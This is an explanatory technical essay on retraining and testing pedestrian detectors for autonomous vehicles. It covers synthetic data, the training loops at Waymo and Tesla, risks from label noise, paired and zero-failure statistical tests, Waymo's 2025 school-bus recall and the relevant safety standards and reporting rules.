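Editing pedestrians into scenes is less likely to help when the detector misses people because of how they look. If it misses people in wet, dark clothes under headlights, a pasted figure with daytime shading doesn't show it what such people look like. The detector may also learn to rely on traces of the editing. If every child between parked cars in the training data has slightly sharp edges, it can learn to look for those edges, do very well on other edited images and fail on the road. Engineers can make this less likely by also editing scenes without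 adding a pedestrian, so that traces of editing no longer predict one. The 2026 method includes some fully labelled real clips to address the gap between edited and real images. It trains in two stages because there are far fewer of these clips than empty scenes.

Generative models can change a whole scene. Waymo's 2025 post describes a simulator that takes a simplified version of a real scene and produces new camera and LiDAR data, with text prompts setting the weather and time of day. The company has since announced a larger system, the Waymo World Model (Waymo, 2026). One example shows a real event, then switches to generated images of a vehicle driving the wrong way. With generated data, a label records what the engineer asked for, which may differ from what the model generated. If the model blurs a distant pedestrian into the background, her label teaches the detector to report people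 where none are visible, so someone has to check the images as well as the labels.

Developers' claims about realism are hard to compare. Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026) reports that the self-driving company Waabi scores its simulator's realism at 99.7%, based on how similarly its system drives in simulation and in the real world. Waymo told Axios that its internal benchmarks show the highest realism to date. Waabi's score measures driving, so it doesn't show whether a detector misses the same pedestrians in simulation as on the road. A more direct test would recreate real recordings in simulation, run the detector on both versions and compare its misses one by one.

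### Training loops at Waymo and Tesla

Waymo and Tesla have described how they turn problems on the road into training data. These accounts are self-reported, and neither company says how many misses it found or how much its miss rate changed after retraining. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) describes Waymo's 2025 post as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

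In that post, Waymo describes two loops. The inner loop uses reinforcement learning in simulation, where the driving system receives rewards and penalties for its actions. The outer loop starts on the road. The AI critic flags poor driving, Waymo generates better alternatives as training data, and the simulator tests the result. Waymo releases the new version only after a separate safety review.

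According to Waymo's August 2026 post, riders and local communities also report cases, and automatic labelling tools sort the data before retraining. These reports could be valuable for finding misses, because a bystander who had to jump back can report it even if the car's sensors didn't detect them. The critic is less independent than these reports. Waymo says that a good critic keeps the driving system from evaluating itself, but according to the 2025 post, it built the driving system, simulator and critic from the same underlying model. If that model has trouble recognising a person in a wheelchair at night, all three may share the weakness.

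Tesla's Elluswamy described the company's approach in a keynote at a computer vision workshop in Honolulu in October 2025, according to *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025). The available summaries of the talk are second-hand. EVBase's *Tesla unveils advanced AI and simulation tools to accelerate full self driving* reports that the fleet produces 500 years of driving data a day and that triggers save the rare cases. According to notes by Merritt, who posts about Tesla, the company has a neural network that simulates all eight cameras, and uses it to replay past failures with new software and to add a pedestrian or a car that cuts in.

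Release notes show that retraining continues but not what it achieves. The notes for FSD v14.3.1, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026), list an upgraded reinforcement-learning stage and a new vision encoder, the part of the network that processes images. Tesla says the encoder improves understanding in rare and low-visibility scenes. The same release made reactions 20% faster, so drivers who notice fewer late responses to pedestrians can't tell whether the car detects them better or only reacts sooner.

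### Retraining an end-to-end network

An end-to-end network may not output bounding boxes that developers can correct, so they train it on better driving instead. In *Learning to Drive from a World Model*, Goff, Hogan and colleagues (2025) use real recordings to train such a network in a simulator, where its actions affect the input it receives next.

*World Engine* (2026) gives a more detailed public account of retraining on failures. The system first trains a driving network on ordinary logs. It then replays each log with the car following the network's planned path, and flags the cases in which the car hits something or leaves the road. It rebuilds each flagged scene in 3D and can generate hundreds of variations, in which other road users might cut in or brake. Finally, it trains the network on these variations through reinforcement learning.

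Two measures guard against forgetting, which is the loss of skills that the network had before retraining. The training data still include ordinary driving, and a penalty discourages the network from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In simplified form, training maximises

reward − β × KL(new ‖ old),

where KL compares the new and old probabilities of each action, as PKL does for a planner's positions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the old network would brake for a half-hidden pedestrian with a probability of 0.1, and the new one does so with a probability of 0.9. KL is then 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) = 1.76. If avoiding the collision earns a much larger reward, the change is worthwhile. Braking on an empty road would incur the same penalty and earn nothing.

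This extra training cut the collision rate of a production system, which had already learned from more than 80,000 hours of driving, by up to 45.5% in a simulated test of over 10,000 scenarios. On a separate public benchmark, it did more to improve driving in rare cases than doubling the original training data. That agrees with NVIDIA's older result that the choice of data can matter more than the amount.

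The researchers ran these tests themselves, and their road test was too short to establish much about safety. The car drove 200 kilometres without a driver takeover, but the true takeover rate could still be as high as one every 67 kilometres (the 95% upper limit). Like Tesla's replay of the pedestrian with a dog, the tests measured driving as a whole, so they don't show whether detection improved.

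End-to-end training doesn't remove the partial-label problem either. *World Engine* relies on labelled boxes to detect collisions and to separate moving objects from the background. If a pedestrian in the logs is unlabelled, driving through her isn't counted as a collision, and she is rebuilt as part of the background.

### When retraining makes the detector worse

Adding many missed pedestrians to the training data can raise the number of false alarms, because the detector also learns how common pedestrians are. Suppose 5% of dark shapes in doorways are people. If the new training data make the odds that such a shape is a person ten times higher, a detector that learns those odds will give it a score of 0.34 instead of 0.05. At a threshold of 0.3, the detector will report every such shape as a person, and 95% of these reports will be wrong. Engineers can correct this by also adding frames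 of similar doorways with nobody in them.

Automatic labels that leave people out can teach the detector to miss them. If 80% of people in dark clothes have labels and the detector can't tell them from the unlabelled 20%, the score that minimises the cross-entropy loss is 0.8 for everyone in the group. If only 20% have labels, the best score is 0.2, and a detector with a threshold of 0.3 would miss even the people who were correctly labelled. If that detector supplies the labels for the next round, those people may lose their labels too.

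Some training methods give wrong labels extra influence. Jin and colleagues warn about one such method, online hard example mining, which concentrates training on the regions with the highest loss. A wrong label often has a high loss because the detector's correct prediction doesn't match it, so the method can select the labels that should have the least influence.

Small sets of good labels carry a different risk, because the detector may train on them too rarely or too often. In experiments described in the supplement to *AIDE*, people corrected the labels on 10, 20 or 30 images, which the researchers added to a much larger set of automatically labelled images. They warn that sampling all the images at the same rate causes problems. With 30 corrected images and 3,000 automatically labelled ones, for example, the corrected images would make up only 1% of the training. Raising their share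 to half would mean using each one 100 times as often as an automatically labelled one, so the detector might memorise those 30 images.

Retraining that targets one visible weakness can also leave others unfixed. When Jiang and colleagues chose training tracks only by vehicle size, the detector improved on large vehicles but not on ordinary ones. Similarly, retraining on pedestrians in dark coats may help the detector find them but not pedestrians with umbrellas or in wheelchairs. Before each round, engineers should therefore check a random sample of the automatic labels separately for each slice they care about.

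## Testing whether the retrained detector is safer

A retrained detector can find the pedestrians it used to miss and still be no safer, because it may now miss others. Engineers check for both improvements and new misses by testing it on recordings not used in training. They count each encounter with a road user once, however many frames it spans.

The test needs a rule for deciding whether the detector found the pedestrian in each encounter. A sensible rule sets a distance by which the detector must have found her and a limit on how long it may lose her afterwards. For a car travelling at 12 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of no more than 4 m/s², the stopping distance is 12 × 0.3 + 12²/(2 × 4) = 21.6 metres, so a detector that first boxes her at 12 metres has found her too late.

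### Why one test set is not enough

Engineers can test the new detector on confirmed misses that they kept out of training. This shows whether the known problem is fixed, but it makes almost any new detector look better than the old one, which missed every object in the test.

A retrained detector can find many of the road users that the original missed without being any better overall. Suppose a detector misses 500 of 10,000 road users. An engineer trains the same network again on the same data, changing only its random starting values. The second network also misses 500, but only 300 of them are the same, because many road users score close to the detection threshold and fall above it in one network but below it in the other. On the original 500 misses, recall rises from zero to 40%, but the second network also misses 200 road users that the first one detected.

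The engineer can measure this effect with a control, a detector retrained in the same way but without the recovered misses. If the control finds 40% of the held-out misses and the new detector finds 75%, the new examples probably account for about 35 of the 75 percentage points of improvement. Jin and colleagues' longer training on the original images served a similar purpose.

Another solution is to use the misses only to identify a condition, such as pedestrians in dark clothes on unlit roads. The engineer then collects every encounter that meets the condition, including those in which the old detector did well. A test on these encounters doesn't favour either the old detector or the retrained one.

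None of these sets gives the overall miss rate. To estimate it, the engineer has to draw random stretches of driving and have people label everyone in them. Sampling from the detector's own tracks would leave out every pedestrian it missed completely.

A random sample may contain few of the most important cases, so the engineer can sample some conditions more heavily and weight the results afterwards. Suppose 5% of encounters are on unlit roads. The engineer labels 500 encounters there and 500 elsewhere, and the detector misses 50 on unlit roads and 10 elsewhere. Weighting each miss rate by its condition's share of all encounters gives an overall miss rate of 0.05 × 10% + 0.95 × 2% = 2.4%. Pooling the thousand encounters without weights would give 6%.

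Tesla estimated that its update might have affected three of nine crashes. Because this estimate covered only known failures, it could not show whether the update made the system worse in other situations.

Both sets must contain no recordings from the training data, and preferably no streets from it either. If the detector trained on one second of a man at a bus stop, testing it on the next second of the same recording shows little about how it handles new scenes.

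A test set also becomes less reliable when a team uses it repeatedly to choose between versions of a detector. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 encounters and keeps the best. If every version has a true miss rate of 5% and their errors are independent, the best will show a miss rate of about 3.7% by luck. The effect is smaller when the versions make similar errors, but it doesn't disappear. Developers should therefore keep a final test set that they use only to decide on a release.

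### Comparing two versions on the same encounters

Running both versions of the detector on the same recordings removes much of the chance variation, because the pedestrians and the lighting are the same for each. The table shows a hypothetical result for 1,000 encounters.

| | New version found | New version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Old version found | 875 | 25 |
| Old version missed | 40 | 60 |

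The old version missed 100 and the new one missed 85, a net gain of 15. The 935 encounters on which the versions agree say nothing about which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 65 would be equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(40 − 25)² / (40 + 25) = 225/65 = 3.46.

If the two versions were equally good, a value at least this large would occur about 6% of the time (p ≈ 0.06). The continuity correction, a common adjustment for small counts, subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it, which gives 3.02, or p ≈ 0.08. Both p-values are above the usual 5% threshold, so the improvement is not established.

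Ignoring the pairing would make the evidence look much weaker. Treating the two miss rates, 10% and 8.5%, as results from separate groups of 1,000 gives a p-value of about 0.25.

The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −0.1 to 3.1 percentage points, so the new version could be three points better and is unlikely to be more than a tenth of a point worse overall. If the true improvement is 1.5 points and the versions still disagree on 6.5% of encounters, a test needs about 2,300 encounters to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The team should fix that number in advance, because if it keeps adding encounters until p falls below 0.05, it will eventually report some improvements that don't exist.

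As in any comparison of detectors, the two versions should run at thresholds that give about as many false alarms.

Reviewers then have to examine the 25 new misses, whatever the p-value. The test counts every encounter equally, so 40 recovered parked cars would outweigh 25 newly missed children. Engineers can rank the new misses by braking demand and look for conditions they share. They can also retrain with different starting values to see which misses recur. Misses that recur probably come from the new training data and need a repair. A miss that appears in only some of the retrained detectors suggests that detection is unreliable in such cases, which is still a concern if the missed object is a pedestrian in the lane.

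### How much error-free testing a claim needs

A developer may also want to show that the miss rate is below a fixed limit. If the true rate is p and encounters are independent, the chance of no misses in n encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that a detector with exactly that rate would pass no more than 5% of the time:

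0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05,

so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2.

The detector therefore needs 2,995 encounters without a miss, or about 3,000. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. For a limit of 1 in a million, the detector needs about three million encounters without a miss.

One miss doesn't make the claim impossible, but it lengthens the test.

| Misses in the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
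|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 |
| 1 | about 4,740 |
| 2 | about 6,290 |
| 3 | about 7,750 |

The developer has to choose the row before starting. Suppose a developer repeats the 3,000-encounter test, with new encounters each time, on a detector that misses exactly 1 in 1,000. The detector has a 5% chance of passing each test and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, so reporting only the successful test would be misleading.

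Many good detectors also fail the zero-miss test. A detector with a true miss rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time, so a failed test is weak evidence that a detector is bad. A developer who expects a miss rate near the limit would do better with a longer test that allows a few misses.

Counting frames instead of encounters can make a tiny test look sufficient. At ten frames a second, 3,000 frames are five minutes of video. Suppose the video shows 30 pedestrians for 100 frames each, and the detector finds all 30 in every frame. If the detector tends to get the same result for a person in every frame, this is a test of 30 encounters. The 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is then 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5%, almost a hundred times the 0.1% calculated from 3,000 frames.

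Real frames of the same person partly repeat one another. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per person and ρ is the correlation between results for the same person. With 100 frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 frames carry about as much information as 59 independent ones, and the upper limit is 5%.

Encounters can also be correlated. Three thousand pedestrians at one sunny crossing nominally satisfy the formula, but they provide little evidence about detection on wet roads at night. The bound applies only to the kind of driving in which the encounters occurred.

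### Replay, simulation and track tests

Testing detection alone doesn't show whether the car would have avoided a collision. Developers use three kinds of test to help find out.

| Test | What it uses | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Real sensor recordings from past drives | What happens after the car acts differently |
| Closed-loop simulation | A simulated world that responds to the car | Whether simulated people and sensors are realistic enough |
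| Staged track test | A real car, real sensors and dummies | Most of the variety of real roads |

Log replay runs the new software on old recordings. It works well for the paired comparison because both versions receive identical data from real sensors. Uber used it to check its revised software on the Tempe crash.

A replay becomes less realistic as soon as the new software would have driven differently. Suppose the car in a recording continued at 12 m/s, but the new version would have braked at 2.7 m/s². It would be 1.35 metres behind the recorded car after one second and 5.4 metres behind after two. The recording still shows the pedestrian from the recorded car's position, and it can't show whether she would have stopped when she saw the car slow down. Replay on office computers can also hide timing problems, such as frames that the car's own computer drops when a street is crowded.

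In closed-loop simulation, the car's actions change what its sensors receive next. Some simulators skip the sensors and give the planner a list of objects, as in the earlier tests of vanishing vehicles. These simulators are fast but don't test the detector. The simulations of Volvo's emergency braking in the Tempe crash had a similar limit because they assumed ideal sensors.

Other simulators generate camera images and laser points, so the detector is part of the test. The result depends on whether the detector responds to a generated pedestrian as it would to a real one, which is hard to guarantee. In the IIHS tests, two cars did not slow for reflective strips, and a simulator that drew the strips as ordinary white cloth could have missed the problem. A simulation also contains only situations that someone recorded, imagined or generated, and its road users follow behaviour models that may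 be more predictable than people.

Track tests use the real car, including its brakes and computer, so they can expose delays that the other two leave out. Their main weakness is the small number of runs. If a car stops for a dummy in all of 20 runs, the upper limit on its failure rate is still 14% at 95% confidence, and that limit applies only to that dummy, speed and lighting. Dummies also don't hesitate, turn back or walk in a group. Track tests are most useful for checking a specific claim, such as whether the car now brakes for a person in reflective clothing, or whether a simulator correctly predicts what the real car does.

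After these tests, a developer can release the software to part of the fleet first. This exposes it to ordinary traffic, where a failure can endanger people. The developer also needs to know how many relevant encounters to expect, or it can't tell whether the detector improved or the cars just had few such encounters.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

Waymo changed its software to stop its robotaxis from passing school buses illegally, but the problem continued. US states require drivers to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop-sign arm to signal that children are getting on or off.

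On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about this one incident. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

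The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations. It asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off until the company could ensure that they would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating during those hours, whether it had a software fix and whether it planned a recall. Waymo refused the district's request, according to CNA's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

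Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025 because cars waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a rule against obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and for some time the rule had not caused this problem. A release dated 20 August 2025 then changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting car as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

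A paired comparison should reveal this kind of new failure, but only if the test covers the whole driving system. A new predictor could be more accurate on average and still trigger an old rule at the wrong moment. Waymo doesn't say in the report how it tested the August release around school buses.

Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November, before it filed the recall. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the road over waiting for a bus with its signals on. Waymo told NHTSA that it had successfully validated the fix, but the report does not describe the tests or give the number of encounters.

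Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to the fault, or about one per 1.2 million miles if the fleet drove two million miles a week. By the 3/p rule, about 3.6 million miles without a citation would be evidence that the rate had fallen, and the fleet could have covered that distance in two weeks of normal school days. The estimate is crude because many of those miles were at night or far from any school bus, and police don't cite every violation.

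The Austin district reported five incidents in November after a software update, according to CNA. Waymo updated its cars gradually, so some of those cars may still have had the old version, but that can't explain the later cases. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes another on 19 December, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January.

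The best-documented incident happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, and its cause looks different from the one in the recall. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo travelling in the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistance agent in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The Waymo then drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hit.

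The car had evidently detected something that might be a school bus, since it stopped and sent a query about one. It had not established that the signals were active, and the person who was supposed to check got it wrong. Changing the rule about obstructing buses wouldn't help much here, because the rule to keep waiting applies only if the system registers that the signals are on. More training images of buses might not help either, though images of different signals could. Waymo told The Independent that it had worked with the district to collect data on light patterns, which suggests that it saw recognising the signals as part of the problem.

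Some incidents may also be older than the fault that Waymo described in its recall. Education Week (2026) reports nine violations in Atlanta since May 2025. If any of them happened before the August release, that fault can't have caused them.

NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026 to assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo completed the fix, according to Claims Journal. The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

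Most of the incidents happened after the fix, so it didn't eliminate the problem. It may still have reduced how often they happened, because the period after the fix is much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the 10 school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it. Then 56% of the incidents would have happened after the fix, even though the weekly number had fallen by more than half. A proper comparison needs the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus in each period. NHTSA requested that number for each vehicle, and the software version in each incident, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), but neither is public.

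*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but interpreting it requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met in that time. If they had met 600 without a violation, the upper limit on the violation rate would be about 1 in 200. The period also includes the summer holidays, and a car can break the law without receiving a citation.

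Neither agency has blamed detection. Waymo's recall report attributes the incidents to the system misreading the situation as one in which it was obstructing the bus, and to an inappropriate rule that made it drive on. Waymo adds that the sensors remained fully functional. The NTSB describes a wrong interpretation by a human in the January incident and a response based on it, but has not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's query does not settle the causes. In a June 2026 recall for freeway construction zones, however, Waymo told NHTSA (2026) that its cars had failed to recognise a zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

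### What standards and reporting rules require

Three voluntary standards describe what a developer should do after finding perception failures. None sets a maximum miss rate, so the developer must choose and justify one.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without any component failing, as most missed detections do. The developer has to identify the conditions that trigger the failure, such as a dark coat on an unlit road, and judge the risk. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer has to improve the system or restrict where and when it operates, and then test again. The standard also requires evidence about hazardous situations that nobody has identified, which is a reason to test on a random sample as well as on known failures. After release, the developer has to monitor the fleet for new problems.

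In one recall, which followed the construction-zone incidents, Waymo limited freeway driving until it could find and fix the causes, according to its report to NHTSA. In another, it chose to keep its cars running in Austin during school pick-up and drop-off while it worked on a fix.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue before there is agreement on a full standard. Data is part of the safety work under this specification, so a developer has to specify what the training and test sets must contain, keep the two sets separate and look for gaps. When a deployed detector misses pedestrians in wheelchairs, the developer should check whether the data requirements left out wheelchair users, not just add a few hundred images.

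UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The developer also chooses safety performance indicators, measurements that would show a claim is wrong. Suppose the safety case claims that the car misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 pedestrians in its path. If the logs show a higher rate, the developer has to find out why and revise the argument, even if no pedestrian was hurt.

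US reporting rules are binding but mainly cover crashes. NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01, most recently amended in 2025, requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving within five days, including any in which a pedestrian is struck. Waymo reported the Santa Monica collision on 28 January, five days after it happened, according to NHTSA (2026). The order doesn't require companies to report a miss that causes no crash. It also doesn't require them to report that a car passed a school bus without hitting anyone, which helps explain why NHTSA first learned of the Atlanta incident from the media.

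Separately, a manufacturer that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days and provide a remedy, even if no one has been hurt. Waymo's school-bus recall, for example, involved no collisions. Deciding when a pattern of misses amounts to a defect is difficult, and the manufacturer usually makes that decision first. If NHTSA disagrees, it can investigate and demand records. In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA cited penalties for failing to answer of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

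UN rules cover more than crashes. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, report critical incidents to the authority that approved the vehicle, and have a process for managing potential safety-relevant gaps. In early 2026, a UN working party completed the text of a broader regulation on automated driving systems, for adoption that June. It adds an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, a safety case, and tests on tracks and public roads, and it also includes monitoring and reporting after approval.

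These UN regulations apply through type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle before sale, while the United States lets manufacturers certify their own vehicles. The same missed detection could therefore matter to an approval authority in Europe or Japan without creating an immediate duty to report it in Texas.
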